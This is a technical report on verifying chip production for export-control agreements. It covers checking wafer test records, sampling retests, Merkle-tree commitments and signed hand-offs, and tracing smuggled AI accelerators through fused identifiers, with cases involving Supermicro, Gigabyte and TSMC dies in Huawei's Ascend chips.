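Die test records should also be consistent with the electrical measurements that the foundry takes on test structures during wafer acceptance. If a transistor's threshold voltage (the voltage at which it switches on) falls by 10 millivolts, its leakage rises by about 30%. Dies from a lot with low thresholds should therefore draw more current at idle and run faster. If a fab says that hundreds of dies failed for drawing too much current, but the test structures show ordinary thresholds, one of the two records is probably wrong.

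The fab could avoid this contradiction by blaming particles, which ruin single dies without affecting the test structures. The fab also writes both sets of data, so the comparison is most useful when the chip designer received its own copy of the acceptance data at the time.

Measurements can show which fab made a chip. *A Machine Learning Approach to Fab-of-origin Attestation* (Ahmadi, Bidmeshki and colleagues, 2016) describes software trained to tell whether a 65-nanometre Texas Instruments radio chip came from an approved fab, using large datasets from the two fabs that made it. A similar test might reveal that someone had filled an invented lot's file with results from another fab. Results copied from a genuine lot at the same fab would probably pass.

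### What existing detectors have been tested on

Much of the public research on anomalies in test data uses two collections of wafer maps. WM-811K contains 811,457 maps from about 46,393 lots at a real fab, and experts labeled 172,950 of the maps, according to *Advanced Clustering Framework for Semiconductor Image Analytics Integrating Deep TDA* (2025). MixedWM38 has 38,015 maps, many with several kinds of defect at once.

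Tolani (2026), in *Hidden Clues in WM-811K*, trained the same type of neural network on four versions of 25,513 maps and measured how well it identified the defect pattern. The score is the average accuracy over eight patterns, with 1 being perfect.

| What the network could see | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the layout of the wafer | 0.38 |
| Layout and number of failures, with failures shuffled across the wafer | 0.58 |
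| Failures shuffled only among dies at a similar distance from the centre | 0.74 |
| The original map | 0.86 |

A shuffled map is in effect a crude forgery. Shuffling failures among dies at a similar distance from the centre preserves rings but breaks up scratches, which are continuous lines. The network's score for scratches was 0.70 on the original maps and 0.35 on maps shuffled this way. These scores measure how well the network named defects, so they are not detection rates for forgeries.

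Tolani also found 92 maps that appeared in both the training set and the test set supplied with WM-811K, even though those sets had no lots in common. An exact duplicate therefore does not prove copying. The number of failures determines how suspicious a duplicate is. Any two wafers with the same layout match if every die on both failed, and Tolani found 14 wafers with no working dies. There are about 900 trillion ways to place 18 failures among 60 dies, so two identical maps of that kind would be very hard to explain by chance.

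Hossain and Ananta (2026), in *Efficient Patch-Based Anomaly Detection Fused with Diffusion Driven Generative Modeling*, trained a detector on 700 normal maps from MixedWM38. It then classified 18,658 other maps as normal or defective. It missed 617 defective maps and raised one false alarm. Its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random defective map as more abnormal than a random normal one, was 0.9985.

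Even if a detector worked equally well on false records, many of the wafers it flagged could have genuine records. Suppose 10 of 1,000 wafers have false records. At those error rates, the detector would flag nearly all 10, along with about seven wafers with genuine records. The figure of seven is very uncertain because it is based on one false alarm among only 150 normal maps in the test set. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be almost 4%, in which case the detector would flag nearly 40 wafers with genuine records.

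A more basic problem is that these detectors look for manufacturing defects, which are common even in an honest fab. A fab that falsified its records would try to make the false failures look like ordinary ones. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) considers falsified yields and proposes using STDF's wafer and bin records to trace them. It presents a design but no experiment, and warns that anomaly detection on such data may not be robust.

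No published study appears to have planted falsified results in real test files and measured how many an inspector would find. A cooperative chipmaker could run that experiment cheaply. One team could alter old files to hide 5% of the good dies, and another could try to find them.

### Whether a generator could fool the checks

Generative models can already produce convincing wafer maps. *Physics-informed generative AI for semiconductor manufacturing* (Banad and Sharif, 2026) argues that such models learn what defects look like without learning the physics that causes them. When a machine part wears out or a supplier changes, the real defects change and the generated ones no longer match them. This helps inspectors, because a forger would have to keep up with every such change and reflect it in the test results, acceptance data and machine logs.

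But a fab, unlike an outside forger, has millions of its own records to train a generator on, and it knows when it replaced a part. With that data, a capable generator could probably reproduce the smooth variation, the mask repeats and the link to acceptance data well enough to pass statistical checks, at least for a few lots among many.

The fab may not need a generator to falsify records. It could copy results from a genuine lot and add a little noise, or it could produce false results with real equipment. If someone disconnects one power needle on the probe card, a good die will fail, and the file will contain a real measurement with real timing. No analysis of the file would reliably expose this. These checks make cheating harder and help inspectors decide where to look, but passing them is only weak evidence that the fab didn't cheat.

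### Retesting chosen dies

Retesting replaces the fab's claim about a die with the inspector's own measurement. It works best between wafer sort and dicing, while the dies are still in place on the wafer and an ordinary prober can reach them. The fab would first commit to its results. The inspector would then choose wafers at random, seal them and retest them with a probe card that the inspector has checked.

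For a share *p* of good dies among the declared failures and a random sample of *n*, the earlier formula for the chance of finding at least one becomes:

```
1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
```

In the earlier example, about 10.7% of the declared failures were good dies, so a sample of 27 would include at least one with 95% probability. If the fab hid only 500 good dies among its 39,280 declared failures, the share would be 1.3%, and the sample would need 234 dies to reach the same probability. Testing them would still take less than three hours, even if every die ran the full program.

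Inspectors also need a threshold for opening an investigation, because some dies that really failed will pass when retested. Suppose data from trusted fabs show that this happens to 2% of failed dies. In a sample of 100 dies recorded as failures, inspectors would expect about two to pass at an honest fab and more than ten at the dishonest fab in the example. If they investigated whenever seven or more passed, they would wrongly investigate fewer than one honest fab in 200 and would catch the dishonest one more than nine times out of ten.

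The best way to choose dies for retesting also depends on how the fab spreads its false results. If it relabels about four dies on every wafer, retesting a few whole wafers will expose it. If it concentrates the false results on a few wafers, inspectors could easily miss those wafers, so they would do better to retest a few dies from many wafers.

The fab could also tamper with the retest, for example by supplying a program that rejects good dies. Inspectors can guard against this by mixing in dies they already know are good or bad, without telling the operator which is which. They should compare the measurements as well as the bins. If a die drew 9.8 amps in the fab's file and 9.7 in the retest, the record is probably genuine. Later methods can use the same idea to match a chip to its earlier measurements.

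Retesting comes too late if the fab has already replaced the good dies with dead ones, so the fab should commit to its test records, and the inspector should choose what to retest, within hours of the original test.

### Locking the records with a Merkle tree

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records into one value, called the root. The fab publishes the root as its commitment and keeps the records.

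The example below uses a toy hash that anyone can check on a calculator. The hash is the remainder when a number is squared and divided by 997. The example covers four dies, and each record is a three-digit number made from the die's X, Y and bin.

| Die | Bin | Record | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 3, Y = 5 | 1 (pass) | 351 | 570 |
| X = 4, Y = 5 | 1 (pass) | 451 | 013 |
| X = 3, Y = 6 | 5 (fail) | 365 | 624 |
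| X = 4, Y = 6 | 1 (pass) | 461 | 160 |

To build the next level, the fab joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each result. Joining 570 and 013 gives 570013, whose hash is 660. Joining 624 and 160 gives 624160, whose hash is 447. Joining these two new hashes gives 660447, whose hash, 053, is the root.

```
                 053
             /         \
         660             447
        /   \           /   \
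     570     013     624     160
```

Suppose someone changes the die at X = 4, Y = 5 from bin 1 to bin 5. Its record becomes 455 and its hash becomes 646. The value above it changes from 660 to 437, and the root changes from 053 to 861. Anyone who wrote down the published root of 053 can tell that the records have changed.

The toy hash has only 499 possible results, so a forger could keep trying changes until the root came out as 053 again. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of records with the same root.

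The tree also lets the fab reveal one record without showing the others. To prove that the die at X = 4, Y = 5 passed, the fab gives the inspector that die's record, 451, and the two hashes needed to reach the root, 570 and 447. The inspector calculates 013, then 660, then 053, and compares the result with the published root. For a balance of 63,000 dies, the fab would supply 16 hashes, or 512 bytes.

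In this simple form, however, the proof lets the inspector work out records the fab did not open. The inspector has received 570, the hash of the die at X = 3, Y = 5, and could guess its record by trying each bin. The first guess, 351, gives 570, so the inspector learns that this die passed too. A fab can prevent this by adding a different long random number to each record before hashing it and revealing the number only for the dies it opens.

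Each die on each declared wafer should have one fixed place in the tree. Otherwise, the fab could enter a die twice, once as a pass and once as a failure, and show whichever entry suited it. The fab should also publish the root, so that it can't give different roots to different inspectors. If the fab later claims to have lost a record, the agreement should treat that as seriously as a mismatch.

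A commitment exposes later edits, but not records that were false or missing from the start. If the fab marks a good die as a failure before it builds the tree, the false record will match the root, and if it omits a lot, the tree will contain no record of that lot.

### Publishing roots and signing hand-offs

In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Naci Cankaya proposes that TSMC commit to the identifiers of the chips it has made by putting them in a Merkle tree and publishing a new root whenever it adds a batch. This would not reveal the identifiers or the size of the batch. Inspectors with clearance could see individual entries later if needed. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, already uses the same mechanism and has recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates.

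Cankaya is mainly concerned about tampering by insiders. An employee helping smugglers could alter a production database to hide which chips they had diverted, and ordinary access controls might not stop someone who already had access. Cankaya also argues that a root published today is more credible than one published during a dispute, when people might suspect that a government had pressured TSMC. This is a good reason to start publishing roots early, especially for chips that TSMC made before anyone had much reason to hide them from an agreement.

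Cankaya infers that TSMC holds such a record, writing that it does so "in all likelihood", although the paper's title sounds certain. The inference is reasonable because chip identifiers are common and useful for tracing faults. But the designer's program often determines what goes into the fuses, and an outside contractor may do the testing, so Nvidia or the contractor could have the fullest list of identifiers instead.

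An agreement would also need records that include each die's bin, which the proposal leaves out, because a list of identifiers doesn't show which dies passed. Inspectors would need the number of entries too, which Cankaya would keep secret. In a footnote, Cankaya considers a record that was fraudulent from the start and calls the threat "somewhat contrived", because it would require making secret chips before governments really wanted them and pressuring TSMC without anyone noticing. That reasoning is fair for past production, but it's much less reassuring for a future agreement, when a government might control the fab and have a strong motive to cheat from the first day.

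A commitment to what a fab made also doesn't show where the chips went. *End-to-End Traceability of ICs in Component Supply Chain for Fighting Against Recycling* (Zhang and Guin, 2020; first published online in 2019) addresses this with signed hand-offs, which are meant to stop people from selling used chips as new. As Cankaya describes the scheme, each company signs the chip's identifier together with a record of passing it on. Making a digital signature requires a secret key, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The fab signs a statement that it sent a die to a packaging firm, the packaging firm signs one that it sent the chip to a board maker, and so on. An inspector who finds the chip can check every signature back to the fab.

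Someone without the right key can't insert a false owner into this chain. In *Blockchain based Framework for Securing Integrated Circuits in the Supply Chain*, Dixon, Cui and Guin add the rule that a transfer counts only when the receiver confirms it. A fab then couldn't claim to have sent 1,000 dies to a packaging firm that received 900, unless the packaging firm agreed to lie.

A signature proves who made a statement, but the statement can still be false. Two companies under the same government could sign a false transfer record, or sell hidden chips without any signatures. A missing signature would show inspectors that something was wrong only if they found the accelerator and the agreement required signatures on every chip.

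### Checking yield data without exposing it

Fabs guard their yields closely. In 2023, the United States asked chipmakers applying for its subsidies to submit data including wafer numbers, production volumes and yields, according to KED Global. Companies and governments in Asia objected. *S.Korea, Taiwan chipmakers express concern about US subsidy criteria* (Lee and Blanchard, 2023) reported that South Korea's presidential office had complained of an "excessive level of information provision" and that TSMC shared the concern. A source quoted in *U.S. chip subsidy criteria could be a ‘burden’, says South Korea* warned, "Experts will be able to tell our strategy at a glance".

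The die balance already gives inspectors the average yield, because it lists both the dies started and the good ones. The remaining secrets are details such as which parts of the wafer fail, how quickly the process is improving and how close each measurement comes to its limit. An agreement could handle these in four ways.

| Method | What the inspector can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | Run any check and return to the data later | A leak exposes everything |
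| On-site viewing | Run most checks in a room at the fab, without taking copies | The fab may control the computer, and experts can remember what they see |
| Selective disclosure | See the records of chosen dies and check them against the root | Checks that need a whole wafer require many records |
| Computed answers | Learn only whether an agreed check passed | The inspector can't follow up an unexpected pattern |

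Full access is best for catching false records, because the inspector can try a new check whenever a fab thinks of a new trick. Legal protection may not persuade companies to accept full access. The US subsidy programme exempted trade secrets from public disclosure, but NIST said it might pass applicants' data to other agencies while coordinating with the departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence. A foreign chipmaker could reasonably worry about that even if nothing became public. A neutral verifier of the kind Ilhan and colleagues recommend might be easier to accept.

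On-site viewing limits copying, but the fab could show the inspector an altered database. The inspector should bring software that recalculates the root from the data on the screen. If the result matches the published root, the inspector is at least looking at the records the fab committed to.

Selective disclosure works well with retesting. The inspector picks 100 dies, the fab opens only those 100 entries, and the inspector compares them with the new measurements. Checks for smooth variation need data from whole wafers, so the fab might also open every entry for a few randomly chosen wafers out of a thousand.

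Computed answers reveal the least. The fab runs an agreed program on its records and reports, for example, that the bins add up to the declared total. The inspector shouldn't rely on the fab's word alone. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving something about data without revealing it, can show that the program ran on the records behind the published root. This should be practical for a calculation as small as adding up 63,000 bins, but would be much harder for fitting a Gaussian process to every wafer.

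Even computed answers can reveal confidential details if inspectors ask enough questions. An inspector who learns the number of good dies in a lot, and then the number in the same lot without wafer 7, can subtract to find how many good dies were on wafer 7. An agreement should therefore fix the list of questions in advance and reserve fuller access for fabs whose answers or retests are inconsistent.

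## Tracing a deployed chip back to its lot

A trace starts with an accelerator that inspectors find in a data center or customs officers seize at a border, whereas checks on a fab's records start with what the fab declared. If the records are complete, inspectors can follow one chip back to its wafer, and from there to the company that was supposed to have it.

### From the chip to the die register

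The easiest way to read an Nvidia GPU's numbers is to run nvidia-smi on its server, but the operator controls that server and could replace the tool with a program that prints numbers from a list of legitimate chips. The inspector should instead start the server from their own drive or move the GPU to their own machine. Either way, the GPU's firmware still supplies the numbers. Nvidia's GPUs normally accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so an operator acting alone would struggle to change it, though a government that could pressure Nvidia might be able to.

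The JTAG test port bypasses most of that software. The inspector needs the maker's description file and may also need a way to unlock the port, because makers often disable test ports on the chips they sell. If a reading still looks suspicious, a laboratory can open the package and examine the fuses, but this destroys the chip.

A module seized from a liquid-cooled rack may not start on an ordinary test bench, so customs officers might need a server builder's help to read it. They should also photograph the package code, board serial number and labels, and read the memory stacks' serial numbers if they can, since those numbers lead to other companies' records.

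Suppose the reading decodes to lot K7R2041, wafer 7, X = 3, Y = 5, the die that passed on its second attempt in the earlier test file. The inspector can decode a plain identifier using its layout and the rule for shortening lot numbers, but usually needs the maker's table for a hashed one. The inspector then converts the coordinates if necessary and looks for the die in the die register, which lists every declared die with its identifier and recorded fate.

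| Entry in the register | What it could mean | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and shipped | A declared chip, or one with a copied number | Follow the packaging and sale records |
| Failed and scrapped | A diverted die, a bad record or a coordinate mismatch | Read the chip again, then look for that die in the scrap store |
| In stock or used as a sample | Theft, or paperwork that is out of date | Count the stock or ask for the pieces |
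| Lot declared, but no such wafer or position | A misread fuse, an undeclared wafer or an invented number | Check the raw fuse values |
| No such lot | An undeclared lot, or a chip older than the register | Find out when the fab made the chip |

Older chips could cause many false alarms. A register that opens in 2027 will contain none of the millions of accelerators already in use unless their makers add them from old files. Until they do, an inspector can't tell an old chip from an undeclared one by looking up its lot. The chip's model helps a little, because any chip whose design reached production after the register opened should be in it.

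The register lists the example die as "passed and shipped", so the inspector moves on to the packaging firm. The firm's transfer records should show the die leaving wafer 7 and arriving on a particular substrate. Final-test and board records then link that package to a server, and invoices link the server to a buyer. Each step relies on different records and can fail for a different reason.

| Link | What it needs | What breaks it |
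|---|---|---|
| Chip to identifier | A reading route the operator doesn't control | Altered firmware, a locked test port, blank fuses |
| Identifier to die | The layout, or the maker's table for hashed numbers | A refusal, or two lots with the same shortened code |
| Die to test result | The wafer map and the right coordinate conversion | Deleted files, or a lot the fab never declared |
| Die to package | The packaging firm's transfer records | An unlogged move between trays |
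| Package to server | A list pairing GPU identifiers with board and server serial numbers | Repairs and swapped boards |
| Server to holder | Invoices and delivery records from every seller | A reseller that keeps poor records or lies |

Finally, the inspector compares the last buyer on record with whoever has the chip. A mismatch can be innocent, since companies resell servers, send them for repair and receive replacements under warranty. The holder should have dated paperwork for any of these, and the previous owner should be able to confirm it.

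### A rack traced from Shanghai to Malaysia

Serial numbers can help trace deployed hardware even without a fused identifier, as a case from November 2026 shows. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), Bloomberg reported that a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China, was in a Shanghai data center. Bloomberg had found the rack's serial numbers in Chinese documents. Three days later Gigabyte, the rack's Taiwanese maker, said the numbers matched a system it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. But Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, says Gigabyte was still investigating whether it was the same rack.

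The trace took a weekend because Gigabyte had a list of what it had sold and to whom, but it stopped at the first buyer. Gigabyte didn't name the customer and says it doesn't know how the rack reached Shanghai. It says the original shipment was legal, and EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) reports that the company had a licence for it.

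The serial numbers came from loan records, in which a borrower pledged the rack as security for $14 million. The records are decent evidence that the rack was in Shanghai, since a lender might inspect it, but a dishonest borrower could pledge a machine it didn't have. Reading the GPUs on site would show whether the rack was there. Each GPU has two large dies, so the rack should return 144 fused identifiers, and Nvidia could check whether they belong to the GPUs it sold to Gigabyte.

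### When a company refuses the look-up

A designer or foundry might refuse to look up an identifier because the answer would reveal its production volumes, because its government told it to refuse, or because it had diverted the chip itself. The inspector may then be able to use another company's records. If the designer refuses and the identifier is plain, the foundry's records may be enough. If the foundry refuses, the designer or the test contractor usually has the sort files. If all of them refuse, the memory maker can still look up the memory stack's serial number and say which company bought it. But only the chip's maker can look up a hashed identifier that includes a secret value.

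National governments can compel companies within their jurisdiction to hand over records. Sources told ABC News that the US Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia over alleged smuggling (*Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe*, 2026). Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026) reports that Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that denies wrongdoing. Interviews are a poor substitute for such records. When two congressional committees questioned Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 11 hours in December 2026, he didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to the Republican majority's summary.

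International inspectors would have no power to issue subpoenas. An agreement could require makers to deposit their die registers with a neutral body before the chips ship, so that inspectors could look up a chip without asking its maker. A company that found this too intrusive could keep its register and answer each query within a few days, proving that the answer matches a root it had already published. If a maker didn't answer, the agreement could count the chip as undeclared.

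These rules would bind only companies in countries that had signed. If two governments signed but bought their chips from a foundry in a third country, that foundry would have no duty to reply. Inspectors would need the third country to join, or would have to require the designer to keep a full copy of the foundry's sort data.

### What many readings show together

The sampling formula for retests also works for deployed chips. If a share *p* of a population is undeclared, *n* random readings will all be in the register with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest undeclared share that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

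```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n
```

For 3,000 readings, *p* is about 0.1%, so if none of the 3,000 chips is missing from the register, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.1% of that population is undeclared. In a very large population, even that small share can be many chips. The table applies it to the estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, on the unrealistic assumption that inspectors could sample from all of them.

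| Readings, none missing | Undeclared share is below | Chips that could still be undeclared |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | About 200,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 20,000 |
| 12,100 | 0.025% | About 5,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 2,000 |

Ruling out even one of the 5,000-chip sites described by Scher and Thiergart would therefore take about 12,100 clean readings. That is feasible, since each reading takes minutes, but the chips must be a random sample of the whole population.

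An inspector who reads all eight GPUs in each of 375 servers gets 3,000 readings, but the formula applies only to independent readings. Someone who installed undeclared chips would probably fill whole servers with them, so the readings count as only 375 independent samples, and the limit rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. Reading one GPU in each of 3,000 servers avoids this problem.

Inspectors also need a complete list of servers to choose from, and an operator who supplies the list can leave servers off it. Inspectors could make their own list by walking through the building and numbering every slot, including those the operator says are empty or under repair. But the result would still cover only the buildings they can enter. A government with 5,000 undeclared accelerators has a strong reason to put them in a building that inspectors don't know about, and inspectors would learn nothing about those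 accelerators from 3,000 clean readings elsewhere.

Sampling works very well if hidden chips are mixed with declared ones. In the earlier example, the fab shipped 21,000 declared dies and diverted 4,194 that it had recorded as scrap. If all of these dies were used in single-die accelerators in the same data centers, one chip in six would contain a die recorded as scrapped, and reading 20 chips at random would find at least one with 97% probability. This assumes that the diverted dies still have their original numbers and that the inspector checks each die's recorded fate as well as its presence in the register.

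One missing chip among 3,000 changes the statistics very little, raising the upper limit on the undeclared share from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The chip may matter much more as a lead, because its lot code, memory stacks and package markings could lead inspectors to a whole undeclared lot. Inspectors should first rule out a misread fuse or an old chip.

### Estimating output from serial numbers

During the Second World War, the Allies estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. They had no access to the factories, and their other intelligence suggested that Germany was building well over a thousand tanks a month. Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie described the work in a statistics journal in 1947. German records captured after the war show which method was better:

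| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from other intelligence | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The simplest version assumes that a factory numbers its tanks 1, 2, 3 and so on up to an unknown total *N*, and that every tank is equally likely to fall into Allied hands. If the Allies capture *k* tanks, the average value of the highest serial number, *m*, is *k*(*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1). Solving for *N* gives the estimate:

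```
N ≈ m + m/k − 1
```

The formula works because the gap above the highest number should be about as large as the average gap below it. Suppose five captured tanks have the numbers 37, 112, 158, 203 and 240. The estimate is then 240 + 240/5 − 1 = 287. Five tanks leave a lot of uncertainty. The factory must have made at least 240, but a total of 430 would still be plausible.

The analysts needed a component with a simple numbering system. Gearboxes were the best because their numbers formed two unbroken sequences, while chassis and engine numbers were more complicated. For the Panther tank, the Allies used the marks that moulds had left on the wheels. They estimated the number of moulds from two captured tanks, and British wheel makers told them how many wheels one mould could produce. From this they estimated that Germany made 270 Panthers in February 1944, compared with 276 in German records.

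A chip identifier contains several fields, so the formula has to be applied to each one separately, and some fields are more useful than others. Anyone who treated the lot code N1A2B as a serial number would wrongly conclude that the fab had started 38,690,867 lots.

The X and Y fields don't help to estimate total output, because every wafer reuses the same coordinates. But inspectors can use them to check a single wafer. If the fab declared 39 good dies on a 60-die accelerator wafer and inspectors found chips from 40 different positions on it in use, at least one die declared as failed was running in a server. Inspectors would need to find nearly every chip sold from that wafer, which could happen if one data center bought them all.

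The wafer field also has a known range, so it can expose an undeclared wafer. Suppose a fab processes 25 wafers in every lot but declares only 24, and the undeclared chips mix with the others. About 120 of 3,000 random readings would point to wafer 25. This works only if the identifiers contain the engraved wafer numbers rather than a program's own count.

The lot field is the closest equivalent to a tank's serial number. Suppose the fab numbers its lots consecutively from 1, and the inspectors read chips from 40 different lots, the highest of which is lot 1,170. The estimated total is 1,170 + 1,170/40 − 1, or about 1,198 lots. If the fab declared only 1,000, it would have to explain the difference. But many fabs make several products, and if they number all their lots in one series, the estimate also counts lots that contain other products, such as phone chips. Letters that stand for a plant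 or a year would also leave large gaps in the sequence.

Inspectors can avoid the need for a sequence by counting how often the same lot turns up. If a population comes from *L* lots of similar size and the inspectors read *n* random chips, the expected number of different lots *D* is:

```
D ≈ L · (1 − exp(−n/L))
```

If 3,000 readings come from 950 different lots, the total number of lots, *L*, is about 1,000. The method works even if the maker scrambles its lot codes, as long as every chip from a lot has the same scrambled code. It fails if the maker hashes the whole identifier, because two chips from one lot then look no more alike than two chips from different factories.

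Both methods need random samples, but data centers buy chips in bulk. If a single delivery filled a site with chips from 20 lots, 3,000 readings there would show the same 20 lots repeatedly. An inspector who assumed the site was typical would conclude that the fab had made few lots beyond those 20.

German factories presumably didn't expect anyone to analyse their gearbox numbers, but a fab under inspection would expect its lot numbers to be analysed. It could skip numbers or start a second series for hidden lots, and it could keep every chip from that series away from inspectors. An inspector with a die register can use the estimate to decide where to look. The estimate may be more useful to a government that has no access to the fab but can buy or seize a few hundred of its chips.

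### TSMC's dies in Huawei's Ascend 910B

In one well-known case, investigators traced a chip to a foundry and then to a customer. *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (Bloomberg Law, October 2024) reported that the Canadian research firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei AI accelerator and found an Ascend 910B chip made by TSMC. Huawei is on a US trade blacklist meant to prevent this. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with a report that wasn't public. TechInsights (2025) has since confirmed that it analysed the 910B's package and die, but its short statement doesn't name the foundry.

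Public reports give few details of how TechInsights recognised TSMC's work. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm* mentions a close resemblance to the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made. Analysts can also cut through a die and measure its transistors and wiring under an electron microscope. Foundries build these differently, so such measurements were probably part of the evidence, but the reports don't confirm it.

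Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* had earlier given a different answer after comparing die photographs of the two Ascend chips. It found significant differences and attributed the 910B to the Chinese foundry SMIC. But a new layout shows only that the design changed, not which fab made the chip.

Clarke, in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*, cites a Reuters report that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered a chip from TSMC that "matched" the one in the Huawei processor. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo was not on the blacklist and denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. The match is strong evidence about which order the die came from, but it doesn't show who passed the dies to Huawei.

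No public report mentions a fused identifier. TSMC could probably identify the order without one, since a foundry has the layout of every product it makes and normally makes each for one customer. A layout match is also hard for a dishonest customer to prevent, because the chip needed its real layout to work. A fused number might have been blank or misleading, since the designer decides what goes into the fuses and the designer here was the company under suspicion.

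However, a layout can't distinguish one lot from another, and it is still unclear how many TSMC dies Huawei obtained. Notebookcheck reports that Huawei used a shell company to obtain TSMC dies for nearly three million Ascend chips, and that a teardown of the later Ascend 910C also found TSMC dies. The three million figure is hard to reconcile with the "thousands" of wafers that *Fab Whack-A-Mole* reported in 2024. Even with 100 working dies on every wafer, three million dies would take 30,000 wafers.

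Fused lot numbers could have helped settle this, if the chips have them. Thirty thousand wafers would fill 1,200 lots, while 5,000 would fill 200. By the formula above, 300 randomly chosen Ascend dies should come from about 265 different lots in the first case and about 155 in the second. A government that could buy a few hundred Ascend processors on the open market could have told the two cases apart without TSMC's records.

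### Dummy servers and moved labels

In the hair-dryer case mentioned earlier, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer between 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors allege that servers worth at least $510 million went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The accused allegedly staged the dummies, thousands of non-working replicas, for an audit by the manufacturer that August and reused some of them for the Commerce Department inspection in December. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection and doesn't say whether it succeeded.

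People allegedly corrupted the manufacturer's audits too. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarises claims in the indictment that one of the accused arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-center space. KION adds that one auditor was allegedly away at entertainment the buyer had paid for while an accomplice sent in photos and videos of the staged servers.

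In October 2026 Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and one of three men charged in this case, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea establishes Sun's guilt on those counts, but it doesn't prove every detail in the indictment or the case against anyone else. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, writes that Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty and that the third man has not appeared in court. The company is not a defendant. Liaw's trial has moved to March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*.

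A replica that doesn't work has no identifier to return, so an inspector who tried to read one GPU in one of these servers would have detected the fake immediately. Even if only half of the servers in a warehouse were dummies, a random sample of five would include at least one dummy with 97% probability. The inspector would have needed power and perhaps an hour per server, but no list of genuine identifiers, because a dead machine in a new server's box is suspicious enough.

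A more careful smuggler could fill the warehouse with working servers that contain older GPUs, or move one working batch from site to site before each visit. The inspector would then need to have a list of the GPUs sold in each server and compare readings from different sites. The inspector would also have to take the readings in person, because a photograph of an identifier on a screen would have been as easy to stage as the photographs of the servers.

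Fused identifiers could also have helped trace the servers after they reached China. If smugglers remove the stickers from real servers, nobody there can connect the machines to a sale by looking at them. The GPUs inside would still return the same identifiers, and Nvidia or the server builder could match those to the original order. But someone would need access to the servers first, and US inspectors can't freely enter Chinese data centers.

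Changing labels can also disguise the product. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case in Texas in which people allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on GPUs with those of a company that seems not to exist, then described the goods as ordinary computer parts. A customs officer who powered up one of the GPUs could have identified it as a restricted Nvidia model from the older codes that are the same on every chip of a type. The fused identifier would have been useful afterwards for finding out who first bought it.

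Other prosecutions depend mainly on paperwork. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes charges against the owner of EarthMade Computer, a California reseller. Prosecutors allege that the owner sent servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, and submitted false documents about who would use them. The charges are unproven, but if they are true, an inspector who asked to read the GPUs at the declared destination would have found no servers there.

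### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exporters to use some method of detecting diverted chips. As of mid-November 2026, it was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Act as drafted would let the government choose among facility inspections, company attestations and signals that show a chip's location.

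Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been diverted. One acceptable mechanism is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. The quoted clause doesn't say how an auditor should identify each chip, so an inventory of serial-number stickers might satisfy it. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random or at short notice, and that a company could move hardware before the auditors arrive. If Congress passes the bill in this form, the Commerce Department could deal with both weaknesses in its own rules by requiring auditors to choose servers on the day of the audit and read each GPU's identifier electrically.

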